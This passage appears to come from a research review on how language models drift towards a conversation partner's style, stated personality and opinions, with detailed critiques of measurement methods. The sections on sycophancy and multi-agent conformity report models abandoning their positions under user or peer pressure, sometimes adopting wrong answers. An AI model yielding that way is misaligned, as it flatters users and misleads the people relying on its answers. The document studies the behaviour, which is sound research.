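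For a construction of average frequency, the odds that the partner had used it earlier were about 22 per cent higher within a conversation than between conversations. The same method gave about 26 per cent for human telephone calls. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the calls covered many topics, which may have raised the human figure.

To see when the change happened, Kandra and colleagues ran 506 usable conversations between one pair of agents and divided them into 200-word stretches. For each stretch, they calculated how often each agent used each construction and measured the distance between the two sets of frequencies. The agents became more alike throughout the conversation, with the largest change in the first stretch.

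That gradual change could also have happened because the instructions lost their effect. Both agents were copies of GPT-4o with different instructions, so they would have become more alike as each returned to GPT-4o's usual grammar. The comparison within and between conversations helps rule this out, because an agent that had returned to its usual grammar should resemble all the other agents more, not just its partner. But the researchers didn't make that comparison when they tracked the pair over time, so their evidence that GPT-4o adapts is stronger than their evidence that it adapts gradually.

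Chang and Wang also looked for change over time in 98 features of style, and report that 59 per cent converged more strongly as conversations went on, while the rest converged less strongly or diverged. However, they judged each feature against the trend for all the features, so a feature could fall into the second group just because it was converging more slowly than average. The split therefore does not show how many features diverged.

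### How timing affects a drift test

Whether a drift test detects early convergence depends on when it takes its baseline. Suppose a model scores 70 for formality on questions asked before a conversation, and its partner scores 40. If the model converges at once, it might drop to 60 in its first reply and stay there. If it converges slowly, it might lose half a point with each reply and reach 60 at the twentieth.

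| | First reply | Twentieth reply | Drift since before the conversation | Drift since the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converges at once | 60 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Converges slowly | 69.5 | 60 | 10 | 9.5 |

If the baseline comes from before the conversation, early convergence appears as a step, with all 10 points present at the first measurement and no change afterwards. If the first reply is the baseline, the model looks perfectly stable, although its partner has already changed the model's style. A researcher who takes a baseline before the conversation but measures again only at the twentieth reply will see 10 points of drift with either kind of convergence and can't tell which one occurred.

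The choice matters for the drift tests described earlier. Luo and Laban ask their probe questions before the dialogue begins, so their score would include early convergence. Ding and colleagues' comparison with filler text would also include it, because the filler contains no partner whose style the model could match.

Leins and colleagues took their baseline after the fourth turn of conversation. A model that converges as early as GPT-4o did would have mostly converged by then. Early convergence is therefore unlikely to explain the later fall in their simulated students' symptom scores, although gradual convergence still could. This assumes that expressed ADHD symptoms converge as quickly as function words, which none of these studies tested.

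A trend line can mislead in a similar way. When Chen and colleagues fitted a line to the model's similarity to its user from the second reply onwards, the line was flat. When they included the first reply, it sloped significantly downwards. That slope reflected the model settling down after an unusually close first match, rather than moving away from the user.

A model that converges quickly can also drift late if its partner changes. Suppose the model always moves a third of the way from 70 towards its partner. While the partner is at 40, the model stays at 60. If the partner becomes more casual and drops to 10, the model drops to 50. Even a test that used the first reply as its baseline would then record 10 points of drift, although the strength of the model's convergence hasn't changed. This could easily happen in long conversations, since Chen and colleagues found that the users' style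 changed too. A drift test therefore needs to measure the partner's style at every turn as well as the model's.

### Evidence against convergence

Some researchers have found little convergence in style, or even divergence. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* (2026) covers 148,484 conversations between people and AI in mainland China and Hong Kong, the largest collection in any of these studies. The two sides converged in meaning in about 77 per cent of conversations but diverged in language in about 57 per cent. The AI accommodated more than the people did, as in the WildChat studies. The conference abstract doesn't name the models, so their age is unclear.

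Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025) found a similar split in *LLMs stick to the point, humans to style*. Models' answers were closer than people's to the question in meaning, but less similar to it in style. In the everyday dialogues that Eberstadt analysed, models' replies were also closer than people's to the partner's message in meaning. Models seem to follow the partner's topic very closely and the partner's style less closely, which is consistent with ChatGPT's high score for nouns and much lower score for function words.

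Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, tested for convergence in the complexity of people's and models' sentences. Their measures included how deeply phrases are nested and how far apart related words are. They divided each conversation into eight equal phases and counted the conversations in which the gap between the two speakers narrowed from the first phase to the last, then shuffled the turns and counted again. When people explained a board game to each other, the gap narrowed in 76 per cent of conversations on one measure, compared with 48 per cent after shuffling. Four of the five collections of human conversations showed convergence on at least one measure.

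The conversations between people and models showed no convergence. They came from a collection published in 2024 that includes chats with GPT-4 and Llama models. The gap on the same measure narrowed in 41 per cent of the 7,850 English conversations, compared with 47 per cent after shuffling.

But this method can only detect convergence that builds up over a conversation. If a model matched its user's style from the first reply, there would be no gap left to narrow, and shuffling its turns would make little difference. If the match was closest in the first reply and then weakened, as it did for function words in GPT-4o, the gap would tend to widen. So the result is evidence against gradual convergence, but it doesn't rule out early convergence.

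Wang and colleagues did find gradual convergence with a broader measure, which detects a relationship between any aspects of complexity in the two speakers' language. For instance, it can link deeply nested phrases in a user's messages to greater distances between related words in the model's replies, which arguably doesn't make the two more alike in the ordinary sense. The effect also disappeared from the German chats when the researchers left out the shorter ones.

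### Dialect and informal style

The clearest evidence that post-trained models hold on to their own style comes from Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*. They wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and then rewrote each of them in British spelling, in informal and formal style, and in dialects such as African American English and Nigerian Pidgin. A model answered every version, and the researchers compared the difference between its replies with the difference between the requests:

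$$\text{convergence ratio} = \frac{\text{difference between the replies}}{\text{difference between the requests}}$$

Suppose one version of a request uses a dialect feature, such as "she keep" for "she keeps", in 40 per cent of the places where it could, and the standard version never does. If replies to the dialect version use the feature in 4 per cent of such places and replies to the standard version never use it, the ratio is 0.1 (4 divided by 40). Kou and colleagues ignored phrases that the model copied from the request, so repeating the user's words did not raise the ratio.

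To see what post-training does, they tested ten series of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. In one series, OLMo-2-7B, the ratio for British spelling fell from 0.171 after pretraining to 0.120 after training on example replies, and to 0.058 after training on people's or models' preferences between replies. Preference training also reduced the matching of informal style in all ten series. The models could still write in dialect. When Kou and colleagues asked for African American English, two of the three families they tested used its features at more than half the rate found in authentic text.

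They also tested five commercial chatbots that are much newer than the models in the other studies: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5. The chatbots' ratios were at most 0.053 for informal style and 0.009 for African American English. The ratios were a little higher for British spelling, at 0.089 to 0.207, and higher still for Nigerian Pidgin, at 0.116 to 0.502.

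These results don't necessarily conflict with the over-convergence in WildChat. Blevins measured how readily ChatGPT repeated a set of frequently used nouns, while Kou and colleagues excluded copied phrases, and a model can repeat a user's nouns in standard English. The models may also have changed between 2023 and 2026, but this is hard to tell because Kou and colleagues tested single replies and did not measure function words. None of the studies that name their models measured function words over a long conversation with a model from 2026.

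Models may also converge more readily on a formal style than on a casual one. After preference training, OLMo-2-7B had a ratio of 0.141 for formal requests and only 0.009 for informal ones. If chatbots in general behave like this, a casual partner would hardly affect a model's style, and a researcher who tested only casual partners could wrongly conclude that the model does not converge.

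## Do a model's stated personality and opinions converge as well as its style?

The evidence for convergence is stronger for opinions than for personality. Models often give up a position when a user or a group of other models disagrees, although they also change some answers when nobody disagrees. Their scores on personality questionnaires can change a lot during a conversation, but there is little evidence that the scores move towards the partner's. In one early experiment, some scores seemed to converge, but the effect disappeared when the researchers compared them with the scores of agents that had no partner.

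### Personality scores that move without a partner

Frisch and Giulianelli (2024), in *LLM Agents in Interaction*, gave GPT-3.5 two opposed personas. The "creative" persona was extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience. The "analytical" persona was introverted, antagonistic, unconscientious, emotionally stable and closed to experience. They sampled many replies under each persona and treated each reply as a separate agent.

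Every agent filled in the Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire of 44 statements such as "worries a lot", which the agent rates from 1 to 5. The ratings add up to a score for each of the five traits in the personas. Each agent then wrote an 800-word personal story and filled in the questionnaire again. Some agents wrote alone, while others first read a story by an agent with the opposite persona.

The creative agents' average scores hardly changed either way. The analytical agents' scores changed a good deal:

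| Trait | Analytical, before writing | Analytical, after writing alone | Analytical, after writing with a partner | Creative, before writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 15 | 17 | 17 | 35 |
| Agreeableness | 11 | 21 | 18 | 41 |
| Conscientiousness | 18 | 32 | 26 | 37 |
| Neuroticism | 13 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Openness | 15 | 29 | 22 | 47 |

The analytical agents' openness rose from 15 to 22 after contact with a creative partner, whose persona scores 47, but it rose to 29 when they wrote alone. The partner's story therefore left them 7 points further from the partner than they would otherwise have been. Without the results from agents that wrote alone, the rise to 22 would have looked like convergence over about a fifth of the distance. Agreeableness and conscientiousness show the same pattern, and extraversion rose by 2 points with or without a partner. Only neuroticism rose more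 with a partner, and it went slightly past the creative agents' score. Frisch and Giulianelli conclude that the analytical persona was inconsistent, not that it aligned with its partner.

Movement towards a partner therefore doesn't prove convergence. The analytical agents may have been reverting to GPT-3.5's assistant default, which is presumably friendly, diligent and curious, like the creative persona. This would explain why the creative agents, which started closer to that default, stayed where they were. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment included no agents without a persona. It also doesn't explain why a creative partner's story slowed the change.

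The agents' writing did converge. Frisch and Giulianelli counted the words in each story that fell into categories such as pronouns and positive emotion, and trained a simple classifier to identify the writer's persona from those counts. It correctly identified the persona for 98.5 per cent of the stories that agents wrote alone, but only 66.15 per cent of those they wrote after reading a partner's story, where guessing between two equal groups would give 50 per cent. The creative agents moved more than the analytical ones, and began to use the words for sadness and other negative emotions that had been typical of the analytical agents' stories.

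The agents seem to have adopted much of their partner's tone. Among agents that wrote alone, those with higher extraversion scores before writing used more positive words (a correlation of 0.70). Among agents that had read a partner's story, the correlation was −0.23, as we might expect if extraverted agents had adopted the gloomier tone of introverted partners. Subject matter may explain some of this, since agents that read a sad story may then write about sad subjects themselves.

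So the creative agents changed most in their writing and least in their questionnaire answers. Later researchers have sometimes missed this distinction. Choi, Hong and colleagues, whose own experiment comes next, cite the study as showing that GPT models tend to adopt one another's persona. This fairly describes the word counts but not the personality scores. The interaction in the cited study was also very limited, because one agent read a single story and its writer never saw the response.

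### Long conversations between similar speakers

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, tested nine models in conversations between two copies of the same model. The copies took turns answering 36 personal questions, such as what would make a perfect day and whether they had a secret hunch about how they would die. The questions come from a psychology experiment on how strangers become close. After questions 12, 24 and 36, the researchers gave the agents fourteen questionnaires measuring 40 factors related to personality, relationships, motivation and emotion. They counted a factor as stable if its scores did not differ significantly between the three points.

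| Model, with no assigned persona | Stable factors out of 40 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 19 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 |
| Qwen2 72B | 16 |

The smallest model in each open family was the most stable. Choi and colleagues think this is because the small models often declined to answer personal questions, saying they were AI. The larger models made up memories and regrets, which became part of the conversation and could influence later answers.

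Each model was talking to a copy of itself and neither copy had a persona, so the experiment shows that a model's description of itself can change a lot without converging on a different kind of speaker. But the partner could still have an effect. If one copy invents a lonely childhood and the other responds with one of its own, both can end up far from where they started while staying close to each other. A similar partner may also help keep a factor stable that a different partner might have shifted.

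Choi and colleagues then gave personas to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Half the personas were "low-influence", meaning outgoing and focused on goals, and half were "high-influence", meaning sensitive and empathetic. The researchers paired similar personas on purpose, to avoid the partner effect that they understood Frisch and Giulianelli to have found. GPT-4o had 2 stable factors with low-influence personas and 6 with high-influence ones, while Llama had 16 and 10. (The paper's prose swaps some of these figures, so these come from its table.)

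If openness to influence caused the drift, the sensitive personas should have been less stable in both models, but they were less stable only in Llama. Even that comparison is weak, because a sensitive speaker paired with another sensitive speaker has little to converge on. Pairing a sensitive persona with a goal-driven one would have been a better test. We also can't conclude that having a persona made Llama more stable than having none. The researchers ran only 10 conversations for each type of persona, compared with 20 for each model without a persona, and changes are harder to detect in a smaller sample.

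The first questionnaire also came late, after each agent had answered twelve questions and read twelve of its partner's answers. The test would therefore miss most of any convergence that happened as early as it did in GPT-4o's function words.

### When questionnaires and text disagree

The creative agents' scores stayed steady while their prose changed. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated student, whose self-report changed less than its dialogue. This may be because a questionnaire nearly repeats the persona's instructions. An agent whose prompt describes it as agreeable can use that word to rate "is considerate and kind to almost everyone". When it writes a story, it has no such cue, and it has just read someone else's story. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the analytical agents had equally clear instructions and their scores still changed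 by up to 14 points.

Different ways of assessing the same text can also give different results. In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) assigned models a high or low level of each Big Five trait and had them debate in pairs on 100 topics, such as nuclear energy and free public transport. Judge models and a word-counting program then separately estimated each speaker's traits from the transcript.

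Three of the judges recognised high openness more than 90 per cent of the time, but according to the word counts, speakers expressed their assigned level of openness at most 51 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. The judges may have been too quick to rate speakers as highly open, since they were much worse at recognising low openness. They also hardly agreed with each other about extraversion, scoring between 0.10 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

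How often GPT-4o expressed its assigned level of agreeableness seemed to depend on its partner. Measured by word counts, the rate was 68 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 65 per cent with Llama 3.3, but only 52 per cent with a DeepSeek model. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may change its personality to suit its partner, as people do. But they compared GPT-4o's agreeableness only with its assigned level, not with its partner's agreeableness, so the drop may not be convergence. The DeepSeek model also followed instructions poorly and wrote messages of very uneven length, which could have disrupted GPT-4o's side of the debate.

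### Agreeing with the user

Research on language models calls convergence of opinion sycophancy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) defines it as a model's tendency to conform to an opinion the user has stated, even when the opinion is wrong. For example, a model that favours a tax at first but comes to agree with a user who opposes it has converged on that user's opinion. This counts as persona drift only if the opinion was part of the persona, as it would be for a model playing a socialist.

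Researchers first studied sycophancy in single replies or after one challenge, and later in longer conversations, with tests such as SYCON Bench (Hong et al., 2025). As *FIGS* (2026) describes it, the user objects for five rounds, and a judge model labels each reply as for, against or neutral towards the model's original position. The test records the round in which the model first abandons its position and how often it changes sides.

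According to *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Hong and colleagues found that alignment tuning, which is post-training to fit human preferences, made models more sycophantic, and that larger models were less sycophantic. Kou and colleagues found that training on preferences made models match a user's informal style less. The same kind of training may therefore make a model keep its own style but give up its opinions, though nobody seems to have tested both in the same models.

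Whether a model switches sides is a crude measure of convergence. *FIGS* points out that a model can soften its position over several replies without switching sides. A model that resists empty pressure also gets the same result as one that ignores a good argument, since neither changes its position. In the debate part of SYCON Bench, the user repeats the same general objection and never makes a claim, so the test can show that a model abandoned its position but not that it adopted the user's.

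*SPINE* (2026) describes a test closer to a real argument, with up to 25 turns in which each challenge responds to what the model has just written. The number of turns matters for research on drift because sycophancy may build up. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) summarises two relevant findings. In a test called SycEval, models that had given in once often kept seeking agreement in later turns. Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the context of an interaction could increase sycophancy whatever its content. If so, a model could move closer to a user's opinions as a conversation grows longer, even if the user never presses harder.

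In conversations with real people, the model's position seems to shift more than the person's. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes an experiment with 266 participants, some of whom discussed an issue with a chatbot that started from a fixed position. The participants' opinions shifted slightly and the chatbot's responses shifted more, so the gap between them narrowed. Personalising the chatbot made the effect stronger.

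A model that agrees with a user may already have held that opinion. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* tests for this by having the model talk to a user who agrees with a claim, one who disagrees and one who is neutral. The opinion is the model's own if it reaches the same verdict with all three, and sycophantic if the verdict changes with the user.

### Selective agreement

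Groups of models can reach agreement without simply giving in to each other. In simulations reported in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), agents' opinions became more alike, but the agents were selective about whom they followed. The researchers had earlier named sycophancy as one of the agents' two main characteristics in the paper's first version, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025).

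The simulations used 140 agents, all running on either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, both small models. The agents discussed the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. The researchers chose it because it has no correct answer for the models to default to. Each agent had an opinion from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each exchange, one agent argued for its opinion, and the other wrote that it accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. If it accepted, its opinion moved one point towards the speaker's.

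An agent that simply gave in to its partner would accept arguments from either side equally often. Cau and colleagues found that the Mistral agents accepted more than 60 per cent of arguments from partners who agreed with the statement more than they did, but as few as 20 per cent from partners who agreed with it less. The Llama agents showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The researchers also simulated agents that always accepted their partner's argument, and most of these ended up strongly disagreeing with the statement, unlike the language models. This result is hard to interpret because it isn't obvious why a rule that treats both directions alike would favour disagreement.

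The wording of the statement, and not only the partner, seems to have influenced the agents. The researchers ran the simulations with one statement saying that the ship was the same and another saying that it was different. The Mistral agents came to agree with whichever statement they discussed. The Llama agents came to agree that the ship was the same, but mostly ended up mildly disagreeing that it was different. An agent that tends to agree with any statement will seem to converge on a partner who supports the statement and to resist one who opposes it. A follow-up paper, *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), calls a shift towards particular positions on the opinion scale "agreement drift".

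*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the partner's influence separately from this bias, the model's usual view of the topic and an anchoring effect. The researchers wrote twelve statements on topics such as climate change, each with a negated version. A model that agrees with both versions is responding to the wording, since the two contradict each other.

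Selective agreement does not rule out sycophancy in chatbots. Cau and colleagues studied agents that argued with other agents, and a model may defer more to a user than to another agent. They also recorded each agent's "opinion" as a number, which the simulation changed whenever the agent wrote that it accepted an argument. They didn't ask the agent again what it thought about the ship, so an agent that accepted out of politeness would look the same as one whose answer would have changed.

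### Public agreement and private answers

In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave GPT-3.5 agents different nationalities and put them in groups of five to discuss questions from international surveys, such as whether the European Union should admit Ukraine. They told some groups to collaborate and others to debate. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion.

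Many agents expressed a different view in the discussion and then returned to their original answer in private, which Baltaji and colleagues take as a sign that they had conformed without changing their opinion. But in the debates, 46 per cent of agents that began as the only dissenter gave a different private answer afterwards, and 88 per cent of those gave the group's answer. People are much less likely to conform when even one other person takes their side, but having an ally made little difference to the agents. When two agents had disagreed with the other three, 44 per cent of the agents in the minority still changed their answer.

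Even so, the group may not have caused all of the change. In groups that agreed from the start, about 15 per cent of agents gave a different answer after the debate. A lone dissenter may also be especially likely to change, because it began with an unusual answer and might give a more common one if asked again. Baltaji and colleagues didn't have any agents answer twice without a discussion in between, so they couldn't measure how often answers change on their own.

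Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice exam questions, and where they disagreed, each copy answered again under several conditions. The copies changed 37 per cent of their answers when they reconsidered alone and 47 per cent when they could see the other copies' answers. In more than half of the latter cases, the same copy had also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone.

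But seeing other copies' answers did influence GPT-4o. It switched to another copy's answer in 29 per cent of the cases where it had kept its own when reconsidering alone. These changes included 349 corrections and 295 new mistakes, so convergence was sometimes an improvement. How often models changed their answers without a partner also varied widely, from 12 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. The same amount of change could therefore be mostly convergence in one model and mostly instability in another.

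In the nationality experiment, the agent that opened the discussion often stated a different opinion from the one it had given in private, even though it knew only which nationalities were taking part. This was especially common in groups with more varied opinions. Baltaji and colleagues attribute the change to expected peer pressure, which would resemble how people in the experiment by Thakerar and colleagues converged on the way they expected their partner to sound. But GPT-3.5's answers may also have been less stable to begin with on the questions the more varied groups discussed.

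The agents very rarely took on another persona altogether. In the collaborative discussions, an agent presented itself as a different nationality in about one message in 200, and this was much rarer in the debates. It usually happened just after a speaker mentioned a country that nobody in the group represented, so the agent was picking up a word from the conversation rather than copying another speaker's persona.

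When the agents in the nationality experiment answered privately, the group couldn't see their answers, but the agents still had the discussion in their context. Anything they had written to go along with the group could still influence their answers, much as students in the experiment by Higgins and Rholes came to believe what they had written to suit a reader. Unlike the students, though, a model with no memory between conversations will answer as it did before once a new conversation starts, because talking to a partner doesn't change its weights.

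## What changes when the partner is a different model?

When two different models debate each other, their last messages are usually more alike than the ones they write after debating copies of themselves. Convergence explains part of this. Models that talk to Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, begin to comment on the conversation itself, which Claude Haiku often does but most of them otherwise rarely do. But models also move a long way in directions unrelated to the partner, and the main measure of a partner's influence can be positive even when the partner has none.

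### Debating a copy and debating another model

Unlike most researchers who test for drift, Ko and Geiping varied the partner. They had models debate 20 topics, such as zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns each. The system prompt placed both models in an online discussion forum and gave one reasons to support a proposal and the other reasons to oppose it. The prompt did not identify the partner.

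In self-play, a model debated a copy of itself, and in mixed-play, it debated a different model. Mixed-play used seven models in 17 pairings, with Grok and Qwen paired twice, once in each order. The models had a side to argue but no assigned character, so any persona that changed was their default assistant persona.

Self-play shows where a model ends up without a different model to converge on. Ko and Geiping turned each model's last message into an embedding of 384 numbers. They subtracted the average embedding for the topic so that two messages would not count as similar just because they shared a topic, such as zoos. The result is the model's endpoint for that topic.

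Each model's self-play endpoints tended to fall in their own region. The regions also appeared when the models discussed the topics without assigned sides, and when the researchers repeated some of the debates. The clustering by model was weak, but stronger than when the researchers shuffled the labels.

Ko and Geiping also report a separation score above 1 for every model, but this does not by itself show that the models behave differently. The score is the average squared distance between two models' endpoints, divided by the spread of one model's own endpoints. That distance includes the spread within each model's endpoints, so the score would exceed 1 even if the two models behaved identically.

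### Measuring movement towards the partner

Call the self-play endpoints of two models $s_A$ and $s_B$, and their endpoints after debating each other $m_A$ and $m_B$. Partnerward pull is how far model A moved towards B's self-play endpoint, as a fraction of the distance between the two self-play endpoints:

$$\text{pull}_A = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

A pull of 0 means no movement towards the partner's endpoint, 1 means that the model went all the way, and a negative pull means that it moved away. Off-axis drift is the rest of the movement, at right angles to the line between the self-play endpoints, as a fraction of the same distance:

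$$\text{off-axis drift}_A = \frac{\lVert (m_A - s_A) - \text{pull}_A\,(s_B - s_A)\rVert}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert}$$

Two more measures describe the pair. A's dominance over B is B's pull minus A's pull, so it is positive when B moved more. Contraction is how much closer together the models ended up than in self-play:

$$\text{contraction} = 1 - \frac{\lVert m_A - m_B\rVert}{\lVert s_A - s_B\rVert}$$

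Suppose there were only two dimensions, and the self-play endpoints were (0, 0) for A and (10, 0) for B. After debating each other, A ends at (4, 3) and B at (8, 1). A moves 4 of the 10 units towards B and B moves 2 towards A, so their pulls are 0.4 and 0.2, and B dominates by 0.2. A also moves 3 units sideways, an off-axis drift of 0.3, and B moves 1, a drift of 0.1. The distance between them shrinks from 10 to about 4.5, a contraction of about 55 per cent.

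### How far the models moved

Contraction averaged 23.6 per cent, so the models usually ended up closer together but stayed distinct. The 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely above zero in 13 of the 17 pairings. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both from OpenAI, contracted the most, at 68.0 per cent. Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up slightly further apart, with a contraction of −1.3 per cent.

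The models differed a great deal in pull:

| Model | Pull | Off-axis drift | Spread of self-play endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.788 | 0.384 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.871 | 0.375 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.869 | 0.072 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.888 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.773 | 0.143 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.773 | 0.138 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.734 | 0.300 |

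The last column is the mean squared distance of a model's self-play endpoints from their average across topics. Ko and Geiping conclude that GPT-4.1 nano is the most malleable and Claude Haiku the most resistant. But GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so its high pull may reflect that pairing as much as the model. Claude Haiku had five partners and clearly dominated four. Its lead over the fifth, Qwen, was too small to distinguish from zero.

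Over all the pairings, pull averaged about 0.46 and off-axis drift 0.82, so the typical model moved nearly twice as far sideways as towards its partner. Nemotron's debates with Claude Haiku are an extreme case. Measured by pull, Nemotron moved more than half the way to Claude Haiku's self-play endpoint, yet the two models' endpoints were only 4 per cent closer together than in self-play. The partner may still have caused some of the sideways movement.

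### Random variation can look like influence

A model's last message will differ between runs, even with the same partner and topic. This variation can produce a positive pull even when the partner has no influence, because the formula uses the self-play endpoint both as the point from which the model moves and as the start of the line to the partner.

Suppose that model A ends at (0, 3) in half of its debates and at (0, −3) in the other half, whoever the partner is, and that B always ends at (10, 0). If A ends at (0, 3) in self-play and then happens to end at (0, −3) in mixed-play, part of that shift lies along the line from (0, 3) to B, so the formula gives a pull of 18/109, or 0.17. The pull is the same if A goes from (0, −3) to (0, 3). In the other half of cases A doesn't move and the pull is 0. The average pull is therefore 0.08, although B had no effect on A.

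Random variation along the line between the two models can bias the pull slightly downwards. But with 384 dimensions, nearly all random variation is likely to be sideways, and the average pull without any influence is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{D^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two models' average endpoints for a topic, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the mean squared distances of their endpoints from those averages. If A's endpoints varied by 10 units instead of 3 in the example, its average pull would be 0.5. B, which doesn't vary, would have a pull of 0 and would seem to dominate A.

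So a model with more variable endpoints will look more malleable, and a steadier one will look dominant. Five of the seven models in the table fit this pattern. Without Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku, the models rank in the same order by pull and by spread. Those two exceptions are harder to explain by random variation. Gemini Flash had the steadiest endpoints but the third-highest pull, and Claude Haiku had fairly scattered endpoints but the lowest pull. The comparison is rough because the spread is measured across topics, while the bias depends on how much a model varies when it repeats the same topic.

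The average pull and off-axis drift are also close to what random variation alone would produce. If a model's endpoints vary equally in self-play and mixed-play and the partner has no effect, the off-axis drift should be about √(2p − p²), where p is the pull. For the average pull of 0.46, that gives 0.84, close to the observed 0.82. The match may be a coincidence, since a real pull with some sideways movement could give the same numbers, but it means these two averages are not evidence of influence.

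Ko and Geiping's appendices include a baseline without partner influence for off-axis drift, but not for pull. For this baseline, the researchers replaced each mixed-play endpoint with the same model's self-play endpoint on a different topic and measured the drift again. The drift was 0.752, compared with 0.817 in the real debates. A model's ordinary variation from topic to topic is therefore large enough to account for most of the off-axis drift.

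A similar test for pull would replace the mixed-play endpoint with one from a second self-play debate on the same topic. Any pull that remained would be bias. The researchers could remove this bias by using one self-play debate as the starting point and another to draw the line to the partner.

Ko and Geiping tried averaging each model's endpoints over all the topics before measuring, which cancels much of the random variation. Contraction rose to 44.0 per cent and off-axis drift fell to 0.550. In 7 of the 17 pairings, the dominance score changed sign, so the other model seemed to lead. They prefer the per-topic figures because averaging hides real off-axis drift and makes the models look closer than they are. But if averaging changes which model seems to lead in so many pairings, we shouldn't use the measure to decide which of two models leads.

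Contraction doesn't have the same bias, because random variation affects the distances in self-play and mixed-play alike. Without any influence it should be close to zero, so an average of 23.6 per cent suggests that something other than chance brings the models together, though this may be the subject of the conversation. A debate about school uniforms can turn to the cost of clothes or to bullying. The two final messages in mixed-play come from the same debate and so probably deal with the same point, while those in self-play come from separate debates that may have gone different ways.

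### What a model does with a copy of itself

Self-play can't show convergence between unlike speakers, because its speakers start out alike. If both have the same endpoint, the distance between them is zero and pull toward the partner is undefined. Researchers can get around this by giving the copies different personas, as Kandra and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Even without personas, self-play can change a model a great deal, as shown by the questionnaire scores of copies that answered personal questions.

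Two copies of a model can strengthen a tendency they share. Suppose a model always replies with 5 per cent more warmth than the message it reads. If the warmth starts at 10, it will be about 43 after 30 replies between two copies. If the partner is instead a model that replies with 10 per cent less warmth than it reads, the warmth will fall to about 4 after 30 replies. The first model becomes effusive in one conversation and cold in the other, although its own habit is the same in both.

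The best-known example is in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic describes connecting two copies of the model and telling them little more than that they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or nearly empty messages. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to move towards, and reports that nobody trained the model to do it.

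The length of the conversation mattered. When the copies could end it at any point, they stopped after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and exchanged thanks but usually without any mystical language. The partner and the task may matter too. In automated safety tests, which gave Claude Opus 4 a specific task or role, the model entered the same state within 50 turns in only about 13 per cent of conversations. Those tests differed from free self-play in several ways, so the lower rate can't be attributed to the partner alone.

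Later Claude models favour different topics from earlier ones when talking to copies of themselves. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises an experiment from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, in about 72 per cent of conversations, and for Claude Opus 4, in about 35 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was performativity, in about 46 per cent, and for Mythos Preview it was uncertainty, in half. *Section 7* of the same summary reports that 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent but circular discussion of the conversation itself, rather than in emoji.

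Claude Haiku 4.5's most common topic was also the conversation itself, in about half of cases. The same model stood out for this habit in Ko and Geiping's debates, although the instructions were quite different. In their self-play transcripts, they found that other models developed other habits. Nemotron repeated slogans word for word, GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased the same bland summary, and GPT-4o mini exchanged praise with its copy while adding less and less to the argument.

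Amplification complicates the use of self-play as a baseline. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the models began in a shared region and moved apart as they talked to their copies. A partner that doesn't share a model's habit may not strengthen it, which would leave the model closer to where it began. Suppose two models start at (5, 0) and move to (0, 0) and (10, 0) when they talk to their copies. If they talk to each other instead and move only half as far, they end at (2.5, 0) and (7.5, 0). Each has a pull of 0.25 and the contraction is 50 per cent, although neither has adopted anything from the other.

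### Habits that spread to the partner

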